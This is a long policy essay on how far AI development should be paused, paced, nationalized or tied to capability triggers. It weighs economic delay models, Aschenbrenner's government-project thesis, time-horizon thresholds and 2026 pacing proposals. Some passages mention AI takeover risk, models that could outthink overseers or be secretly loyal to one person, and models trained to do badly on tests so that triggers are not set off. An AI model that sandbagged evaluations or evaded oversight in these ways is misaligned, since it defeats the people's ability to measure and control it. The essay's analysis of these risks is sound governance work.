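A delay is more valuable if people learn something from it. Acemoglu and Lensman model a new technology that speeds up growth in every industry but may turn out to be disastrous. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage in each industry using the technology is one to five times that industry's output, and half the industries can't switch back. The technology looks safer as time passes without a disaster. After 20 such years, the chance that one is still coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

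The best policy in this model is to let the least dangerous industries adopt the technology first and the others follow slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Adoption is slower for the more productive technology because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. But in industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

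The model doesn't support a 40-year pause on training, because it is about where people use a technology, and some industries start using it early. It also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more. If the worst dangers appear only in systems more capable than today's, a pause could last twenty years without revealing whether those systems are safe.

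Their results fit better with a rule that keeps AI out of the most dangerous uses until there is more evidence. They show that such a rule can work better than letting companies decide. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That may be true of ordinary accidents, but not of human extinction, because no one would be left to pay or receive damages.

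### How fast safety research reduces the risk

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. His calculation covers only people alive today, who on average have about 40 years left. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase expected lifespans unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

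When waiting is possible, the best delay depends mainly on how fast researchers can make AI safer. The table gives the best delay under the basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which assumes that AGI is ready to launch. If risk falls by 10% a year, a 20% risk becomes 18% after one year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
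| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense mostly when the risk is high and falls at a moderate speed. If it falls quickly, researchers need only a short delay, and if it hardly falls at all, people die while they wait and gain little. The best delay also depends on how people value future life. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years if people discount future years of life by 3% annually. It returns to zero if life after AGI is also twice as good as life before it.

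Other versions of the model include the date of AGI. Bostrom assumes that safety research advances moderately before AGI exists, much faster for about a year once researchers can study the real system, and then more slowly again. With a starting risk of 80%, the best pause after AGI is built lasts 6.3 years if AGI exists today, but only 1.3 years if it is twenty years away, because researchers will have done much of the work by then. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best policy under these assumptions would be close to the opposite of an early pause. With a starting risk of 50%, they should skip almost the whole twenty-year wait, build AGI at once, and pause for 1.3 years before launching it.

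That conclusion holds only if the burst of safety progress happens and whoever has just built AGI stops to use that progress. Bostrom doesn't treat the models as policy advice, and lists more than a dozen ways in which a real pause could backfire. The moral assumptions are also controversial. If average life expectancy were the only measure, killing 97% of people today so that the rest could live for 1,400 years or slightly longer would also be justified. Jones notes that many people would regard a chance of extinction as worse than the certain death of the same fraction of the population. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration of AI that Bostrom's paper supports "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

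Counting future generations changes the answer more than any plausible change in the date. Bostrom's formula implies that another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.4 percentage points when the risk is small, or 1.2 points when it is 50%. Carlsmith points out that for civilization as a whole, the downside of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys it in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 points.

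In the table's case with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months for people alive today and about 29 years for the survival of civilization. This assumes that safety research keeps up the same pace throughout, which neither Bostrom nor Carlsmith expects. But the example shows how two people with identical forecasts could disagree by decades about how long to wait.

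### The argument for a pause at any date

PauseAI US, a campaign group, wants an indefinite pause on developing the most capable AI models until it is safe to continue. It argues that a new forecast of AGI changes nothing, because the risk has been too high and too close for years, and that demanding a pause has made sense at every level of AI ability since GPT-4. It considers a plan too fragile if it needs changing whenever a new model comes out. It also argues that people who chase every forecast give up good projects that would have the most effect in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which are usually worse.

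This is a good argument about campaigning, but it doesn't show that the policy's drawbacks are equally large at every date. To justify a pause during an eighteen-year wait, supporters have to believe that the danger outweighs eighteen years of those drawbacks, and many do.

In the invented example, if the benefit at arrival were more than about 5,400 units instead of 1,000, the standing pause would be better than the triggered pause even after eighteen years, because the triggered pause's 30% chance of starting too late would be too dangerous. So PauseAI's position is consistent with a long timeline if the catastrophe is likely or bad enough. But it also requires the standing pause to hold for eighteen years. If the chance of it holding were only 70%, the triggered pause would be better, however great the danger.

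A cap avoids much of this problem. Suppose a law forbids AI that could take over AI research from people, and companies can't build such a system until 2043. Until then, the law costs companies almost nothing, and the government pays mainly for monitoring. If, in the example's units, the cap costs 5 a year for the first sixteen years and 100 a year for the last two, when it holds companies back, the total is 280 instead of 1,800. If AI reached that level in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the same law would restrict companies almost at once.

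This makes a ban on superintelligence easier to reconcile with a long timeline than a ban on training better models. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord explains why he thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away and why a ban on superintelligence and a US-China treaty are both possible. But lawmakers would have to define the forbidden ability years before anyone has seen it. A threshold set too low would turn the ban into an ordinary pause, and one set too high might take effect too late.

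### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

Carlsmith argues for being able to slow or stop AI development if evidence shows that safety requires it, which is a more modest proposal than pausing now. He reasons that safety research takes time, and that if there are realistic situations in which people survive only by slowing down, a country that has ruled out slowing down has no plan for them. The argument requires only that such a situation is plausible and that the preparations aren't too expensive or dangerous. It doesn't depend on AGI being near or catastrophe being likely.

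Carlsmith argues that rival countries can each have a reason to hold back from rushing to build superintelligence if each trusts the other to do the same, contrary to the common view that preparation is useless because rivals would never hold back. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which may well be worse than anything you would gain by winning. The example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it will rush whatever the other does.

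Carlsmith also criticizes some supporters of restraint for sometimes talking as if a pause would be worthwhile even with a risk of 1% or less, and should continue until somebody can prove that AI is safe. But if the remaining risk is small and falling slowly, the danger from pandemics and wars during the pause may be greater than the danger the pause removes, so a policy that imposes a pause also needs a way to lift it.

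Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's evidence of safety and let it take the next step, much as regulators certify aircraft. This is much harder between rival countries. An American company might have to show its most valuable algorithms to an international body whose staff could pass them to China, where a secret project could use them. Sharing everything openly would avoid suspicion, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage in algorithms.

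During a long wait, preparing to pause has few of the drawbacks of pausing. Companies keep training models, patients get better medicines, and researchers keep learning from new systems. The government has to maintain its monitoring equipment and keep its staff in practice. The danger that somebody misuses the system for pausing can grow over eighteen years. Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about a national regulator that approves or rejects AI systems without building any itself. He worries more about a single government or joint project that controls the most powerful AI and also decides whether anyone else may develop it.

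## Nationalizing AGI development

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will create the kind of project that worries Carlsmith, one that would build the most powerful AI and stop other countries from building it. He argues that no other response is plausible. Much of his argument depends on AGI being close, and a government that acted on it too early would have trouble reversing the decision.

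### Aschenbrenner's argument

The case for a government project has five steps, some of which depend on the date much more than others.

| Step | Does it depend on the date? |
|---|---|
| AGI could arrive by about 2027, and superintelligence by 2030. | Yes, entirely |
| Superintelligence would be so powerful a weapon that a lead of a few months might decide a war. | No, but it assumes that AI improves very fast after AGI |
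| AI companies can't protect their weights and methods from Chinese spies. | Partly, since security can improve over several years |
| Company executives shouldn't command such a weapon, and competition would push them to neglect safety. | Hardly at all |
| Regulation is too slow, so the government must take charge around 2027 or 2028. | Yes, almost entirely |

Aschenbrenner partly agrees, writing that regulation "may be appropriate in worlds in which AI develops more slowly". He argues that it would fail in a year when the situation changed every week and officials had to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run while China caught up.

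According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Two years later, IFP still estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones. This suggests that weak security has not yet ended the US lead, but it doesn't rule out theft, because stolen methods are of limited use without enough chips.

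Aschenbrenner thinks the government's arrangement with AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't expect the government to seize the companies and put their researchers on the military payroll. The leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would control the work, though the companies might stay nominally private.

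The chapter is also partly a prediction. Aschenbrenner describes its main claim as "not normative, but descriptive" and compares the change he expects to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks. Someone could agree that a frightened government will take over AI and still think the takeover would be a mistake.

### What the US government did in 2026

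Nationalizing AGI development had some official support by 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). But in 2026, much of the talk in Washington about public ownership concerned sharing AI companies' wealth.

In June President Trump said that AI executives would visit the White House to discuss giving the public a stake in their companies. The administration had taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel the year before (Cappelletti and Kim, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, 2026). OpenAI then proposed giving the government 5% of its stock, worth about $42.6 billion, according to news reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), a commentary hostile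 to the idea. A stake of that size would bring in money without giving the government control.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further. It would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to give half their stock, including voting shares, to a public fund, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The president would appoint the fund's seven-member board, subject to Senate confirmation, and Sanders wants the board to be able to block harmful developments. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

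The administration has preferred cooperation. On September 29 it announced an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

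Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Having an intelligence chief in charge fits Aschenbrenner's prediction. But according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the force's job is to coordinate federal policy and deal with industry and public groups, not to build AGI.

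The Energy Department leads a large AI program, the Genesis Mission. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to its 278 projects. The projects use AI to speed up scientific research, which would be useful whether or not AGI was near.

None of these steps amounts to the project Aschenbrenner predicted, though the prediction has until the end of 2028 to come true. Some arguments for public control don't depend on a date. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving people's jobs and freedom in the hands of a few very rich owners, a concern that would apply equally in 2045. Adam Thierer opposes public control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that every major technological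 revolution prompts calls for sweeping political control.

### If AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045

If the government started Aschenbrenner's project in January 2028, Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast would imply a 37% chance that it ran for more than five years without producing AGI. Ord's median for transformative AI implies about an even chance that the project would not have produced it after ten years.

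*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) reports that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year at their peaks, equivalent to about $80 billion in 2020. At $80 billion a year, a project that began in 2028 would cost $560 billion by 2035 and $1.36 trillion by 2045. Aschenbrenner expects a much larger budget. Some of the money would replace private spending, but a secret project would have fewer customers to help pay for it.

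Levin and Maas argue that a crash program works only once researchers have divided the problem into parts that many teams can tackle at the same time, a stage they call the "runway". In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its output on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. The Pentagon's research agency seems to have spent too early on AI. From 1983 to 1993 it put about $100 million a year into the Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of something like AGI, with a very primitive idea of what AGI would require.

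Aschenbrenner has a better case now than that agency had in 1983. In 2020 Levin and Maas took the lack of multibillion-dollar budgets at AI labs as a sign that the field had not reached the runway. By the same reasoning, today's budgets suggest that it has, or at least that investors think so. Public money could speed up AGI's arrival if the delay is due to scarce chips and electricity. But if researchers are missing an important idea, the project would mostly build larger versions of systems that don't work well enough.

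A merged project would also have to choose among research approaches before anyone knew which would succeed. Kannegieter recalls how different the field was in 2014, when generative adversarial networks, which train two AI systems against each other, were new. A national project built around that year's best ideas would have started without the transformer. It could have changed course later, but a single management would have had to admit a mistake, whereas competing companies can try different approaches.

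Competition also gets new technology to the public. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 Forethought research note, points out that rival companies have a strong incentive to sell better AI sooner, more widely and at lower prices. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to flourish after the initial danger has passed, as Boeing's work on military bombers led to the 707 airliner. On a short timeline, people might wait a few years for those benefits. If the danger doesn't begin until 2045, they could wait two decades, unless the government let companies keep selling all but the most advanced AI.

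Secrecy would also do more harm the longer the project lasted. Kokotajlo argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would increase the risks of losing control of AI and of concentrating power. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins of 2026, but a classified project might have kept them secret. Outside safety researchers would fall a year behind during a one-year project, but after seventeen years few of them would ever have worked with the most advanced systems.

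The project could also start an international race to AGI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that other countries would probably find a US national project alarming, especially if Americans called it a Manhattan Project. According to Levin and Maas, a country would probably reason that if it can sprint to AGI, so can its rival. An American project in 2028 might therefore prompt a Chinese one many years before either could succeed.

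Finally, nobody knows who would be in charge when AGI arrived. Americans will elect a president twice between 2027 and 2035, and five times by the end of 2044. Aschenbrenner has more trust in the long-standing checks on American governments (the courts, the constitution and the military's refusal to follow illegal orders) than in the special governance structures of AI companies, which "collapsed the first time they were tested". His criticism of the companies is fair, but a project that controlled the only advanced AI could weaken those checks on government. Forethought thinks a single project would make a coup easier, partly because fewer outside experts would be able to detect an AI secretly loyal to one person. Its best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain.

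### Why the project would be hard to undo

Ending a national AGI project would be much more complicated than repealing California's SB 53, after which companies would stop filing reports and otherwise carry on as before. The government would have to decide who got the model weights and the data centers, and how much of the research to declassify. It would also have to find investors willing to finance new companies that a later president might nationalize. Contractors would have reasons to oppose closure, as would members of Congress with project sites in their districts.

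The Strategic Computing Initiative ended after ten years, so a disappointing government program can close. But it was small and hadn't absorbed a private industry. Nuclear technology, which Aschenbrenner cites as a hopeful precedent, suggests that private companies would, at best, regain part of the industry. Private companies developed civilian nuclear power, but the government has kept the weapons.

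Closing the project would get harder as its AI improved. Congress could cut the budget in 2031 if AGI were still distant, but it would have less leverage once the project's AI could outthink its overseers. If China had started its own project in response, that project could continue after the American one closed. Congress could also add market mechanisms and legal checks, such as letting many companies sell services based on the project's models. Forethought objects that these would be easier to abandon than real competition, because the project wouldn't need them to survive.

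A government AGI project is difficult to privatize, but it may be relatively easy to pause, or even stop altogether, if the people running it want to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that slowing down requires less coordination when there are fewer developers, and that a national project could switch to designing the technology for an international halt if its leaders decided its work was too dangerous.

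### Preparing without taking over

Waiting to nationalize is also risky. Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is inevitable, it should start a couple of years before the crisis, because improving security, preparing officials and getting a merged laboratory working all take time. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for research, and the full Manhattan Project effort didn't start until December 1941. A government that took over several AI companies in a panic might drive away their staff, interrupt safety work and put whoever was available in charge.

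But if AGI arrives in 2045, a couple of years before the crisis would be 2043. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the argument supports doing the slow parts now, and most of them don't require the government to control the companies.

Security is the clearest case. The larger version of RAND's secure facility would cost at most $345 million, less than two days' spending at $80 billion a year. Forethought points out that the government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, without merging them. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, but it would be a more tempting target and might provoke attacks earlier.

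A contingency plan would cost even less. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but describes how it could do so more safely:

- Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or reject the training of new models.
- Staff would have to present evidence that a model was safe before moving to the next stage, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.
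- Employees could raise safety concerns through a protected channel that had to resolve them, not just record them.
- A separate group would prepare responses to the theft of weights, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power.

Officials could write and rehearse such a plan in 2027 and revise it every few years. They should also plan how the project would end. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first AGI project might in effect become a world government, and favors a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary arrangement. An end date would be especially useful if the government started the project too early, because Congress would have to decide whether to continue it, but it would offer less protection once the project had AGI.

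Emergency powers are riskier. The Defense Production Act already lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a president might use it to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train advanced models. This could have much the same effect as nationalization, but lawyers disagree about whether the act allows it, particularly without the approval of Congress or the courts.

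Congress could instead write a narrower law that lets the government guard a data center, move weights to a secure facility or stop a particular training run, but not take ownership of a company or use its models. The powers could lapse after 90 days unless Congress voted to extend them. Winter and Bullock's worry about abuse would still apply, since several presidents could hold these powers over eighteen years. But without such a law, a president in a crisis would probably stretch the Defense Production Act, which contains no limits designed for AI. If the narrow law also ruled out that use of the act, future presidents could have less power over AI companies than they may have now.

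## Triggers set by AI capability

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when AI systems reach a measured level of ability. If Congress gives the government power to stop a training run, a capability trigger could determine when officials should use it. The same law could then work in 2027 or 2045, whereas setting a date would require lawmakers to guess how fast AI will improve.

### If-then commitments

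Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organization. The first, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), considers how to prepare for AI that could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction. The best models of 2024 could not do this, and governments and companies did not want to slow AI down unnecessarily. The second paper (Karnofsky 2024) gives the full formula: if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and if necessary the company will delay the model until they are.

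A law needs more detail than that. It must specify the quantity measured, the threshold, who does the measuring, the response, the response time, and the condition for lifting the restriction. For example, Congress could require a company to stop using its newest models for AI research within six months of one of its models reaching a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, in tests run by CAISI. The company could resume once independent examiners found that it could reliably catch a model sabotaging that research.

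Lawmakers should specify the condition for lifting a pause. The gain-of-function pause of 2014 was meant to last until the government adopted a new policy, but officials did not say how safe the research had to become. Irving proposes a more definite condition, under which a company that pauses alone would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause.

Response time can matter even more. After a workshop with 20 experts, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) set two thresholds for automated AI research in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If a company waited for a threshold before starting work, most of these practices would be ready more than two years too late.

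### A trigger at 160 hours

Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Reaching 160 hours would take about 2.6 doublings (log₂(160/27)). The table shows how long that would take at three speeds, and how far the horizon would have grown by the time a response took effect.

| Doubling time | Time until the trigger | Horizon if the response takes 6 months | Horizon if the response takes 18 months |
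|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (the present rate) | 9 months | 510 hours | 5,100 hours |
| 7 months (the rate from 2019 to early 2025) | 18 months | 290 hours | 950 hours |
| 24 months | 5 years | 190 hours | 270 hours |

At the present rate, the rule would take effect around the end of August 2027. If progress slowed to one doubling every two years, it would take effect around the beginning of 2032. If the horizon stopped growing at 100 hours, the rule would never take effect. Nobody has to amend the law in any of these cases. Until the rule takes effect, the government pays only for the tests, which is why a triggered pause did so well in the earlier invented example when AGI was far away.

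But the rule gives the least warning when progress is fastest. Taking six months to respond hardly matters at the slowest speed in the table, while at the present speed the horizon would more than triple in that time. A government could plausibly take eighteen months. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that writing a federal regulation routinely takes 12 to 24 months, after which companies can sue to block it. After eighteen months at the present speed, models would be able to do tasks that take a person two and a half years.

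The government could compensate by setting the threshold lower. At the present rate of progress, to have its restrictions in force by the time models reach 160 hours, it would need a trigger at about 50 hours if it takes six months to respond, and at 5 hours if it takes eighteen. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the best measured model had already reached about five hours in January 2026. A government that needs eighteen months should therefore have started almost a year ago.

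Lower thresholds impose restrictions too early if progress slows. With a doubling time of 24 months, a trigger at 50 hours would start the restrictions nearly three years before models reached 160 hours. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by basing the rule on the rate of progress, so that it took effect when the horizon was projected to reach 160 hours within six months at the previous year's rate. This rule would be harder to explain, but it would give about the same warning at any steady rate of progress.

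### What to measure

Time horizons have the advantage that an outside organization measures them and most people can understand them. But estimates for the best models are imprecise because few test tasks are long enough. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra says the interval is wide because models could already do most of the test's tasks. METR has since added longer tasks.

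The same measurement error shifts a trigger's date more when progress is slow. If testers overstate a horizon by a factor of 2.3, the trigger comes about four months early at the present rate, but almost two and a half years early if the horizon doubles every 24 months.

Task length may also be the wrong thing to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research needs this kind of judgment, so models could pass 160 hours on coding tasks well before they could run a research program.

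A benchmark index combines the results of many tests into one number. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. An index is less likely to depend on the quirks of one test, but companies and outsiders can still disagree about what the results show. IFP found that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a new, faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

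The share of AI research done by AI is more closely related to the danger that most supporters of pacing worry about. Clymer and colleagues consider most of a company's research automated once losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. No company will test this by laying off half of those employees, so regulators would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much code agents write and what staff report in surveys.

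Regulators could also measure how much AI has sped up AI progress, but this is hard even for investigators with unusual access. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3, so if a law had set its trigger at a factor of two, nobody could have said whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The baseline would also become a problem if AGI took much longer to arrive. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress slowed for a decade and then returned to that speed, the return would not count as acceleration.

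Finally, the government could ask experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe directly. Risk is what ultimately matters, but it is the least objective of these quantities, and a company that wants to continue would try to influence it first.

### The employee letter and the four pacing options

The July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies did not specify a trigger, and IFP notes that it gave no specific justification for its claims about automation, danger and pacing. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and former Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis have suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development.

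At least one signer, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of AI progress still much faster than today's, according to his remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

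IFP proposes an if-then rule, partly because people who disagree about timelines can both accept one. If a restriction starts only when AI does most AI research by itself, someone who thinks that will never happen should expect the restriction never to take effect, while someone who expects it next year should expect the restriction to start then.

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four options for the US government:

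1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their best models, including private ones. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies use at least, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, whose code and results they mostly have to publish. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
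3. **A limit on the models that do AI research.** Companies may use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
4. **A ceiling on risk.** Independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government requires it to stay below a limit.

The pause is a stopgap until one of the other options is ready. The Project would have the government choose the second or third option and eventually move to the fourth. The second option requires publication so that auditors don't have to distinguish safety research from other research. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and have to give the results to its competitors.

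Only the fourth option is itself a trigger, but the Project ties the whole program to a milestone it calls Automated Coder. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at about that point, but its members disagreed about whether to start earlier. If the government waits, it could change its mind, or debate about whether AI has reached the milestone could last until AI has passed more dangerous ones. The members agreed that the government should immediately try moderate pacing to gain experience.

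The Project's illustrative risk ceiling is 1% a month for each company. The Project assumes that, at full speed, AI would take a year and a half to get from Automated Coder to outdoing top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The ceiling is meant to reduce that chance to about 40%, which the Project thinks is as low as the United States could get alone without falling behind China. The Project acknowledges that this is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

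The ceiling also depends on a short transition. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, together they would have a 42% chance of causing a takeover within 18 months, but an 84% chance within five years. If AGI is far away and today's models are fairly harmless, the ceiling would barely constrain the companies, because their risk would be well below it. But if dangerous AI arrived and then improved slowly, they could obey the law every month until a catastrophe was likely. A law meant to last would need to limit total risk as well as monthly risk.

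### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. On November 30, he proposed a way to do this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

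Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company is also delaying the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model in a separate analysis. The table compares their results with an estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) for a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

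| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher; 4 weeks for AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher; 3.5 to 5 months for AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
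| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year for the rapid self-improvement of AI | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. He generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only significant improvements, so a company might avoid the wait by introducing many minor ones. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that companies keep to it throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has described its version as an experiment. Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock is weaker support than it looks, because both analyses used the same model.

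The wait gains so little time because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Even if each wait stopped all research for 14 days, six waits would add only twelve weeks, while Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

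The small effect of a waiting period appeals to someone who expects a long wait for AGI. The rule adjusts to the speed of progress without any threshold. At the present rate, a 90-day-old model has a time horizon about 43% shorter than the newest model's. If horizons doubled every two years, the difference would be about 8%, and researchers would hardly notice the rule. Even the nine-month limit in the AI Futures Project's third option would then shorten the horizon available to them by only about 23%, compared with 82% now. A government could adopt such a rule today and keep it for eighteen years with a modest burden, although auditors would have to monitor compliance the whole time.

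### How triggers fail

The most basic problem is that a regulator may not know what a company has built. The 27-hour figure is for public models, and at the present rate a private model nine months ahead of them would already have crossed the 160-hour threshold. In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues wrote that the American and British AI institutes had no way to track the models companies used internally for research. California now gets a summary of companies' own risk assessments about every three months, but a horizon can nearly double in that time. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to do this.

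Companies can also hide computing power. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing requires auditors to account for all of a company's chips, because a company could otherwise obey the rule on some chips and break it on the rest. This is true even of a waiting period, which isn't defined in terms of computing power.

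When a test result has legal consequences, companies have a reason to influence it, for example by training a model to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the test tasks and having other AI systems search the company's research for signs of cheating. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that a company required to stop when its models look dangerous has less reason to run tests in which they might misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered the break-ins of 2026 through such tests.

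AI can also jump past a threshold between two measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. A trigger set at six hours would have given no warning. Rules that only delay training runs make these jumps larger, because unused research builds up during the delay. Lifland therefore prefers rules that also slow the research.

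False alarms are the opposite problem, and a long timeline gives them more time to occur. In March 2026, a trigger set at 60 hours would have been inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, although the best estimate was only 12 hours. A rule that takes effect whenever the upper end of the interval crosses the threshold will often be premature, while one that waits for the lower end may be years late when progress is slow. A sensible compromise would be to respond to a possible crossing with light measures, such as extra tests and a review of the company's security, and to restrict research only after a second measurement. At the present rate, the horizon would grow by about 21% during a month spent on that second measurement.

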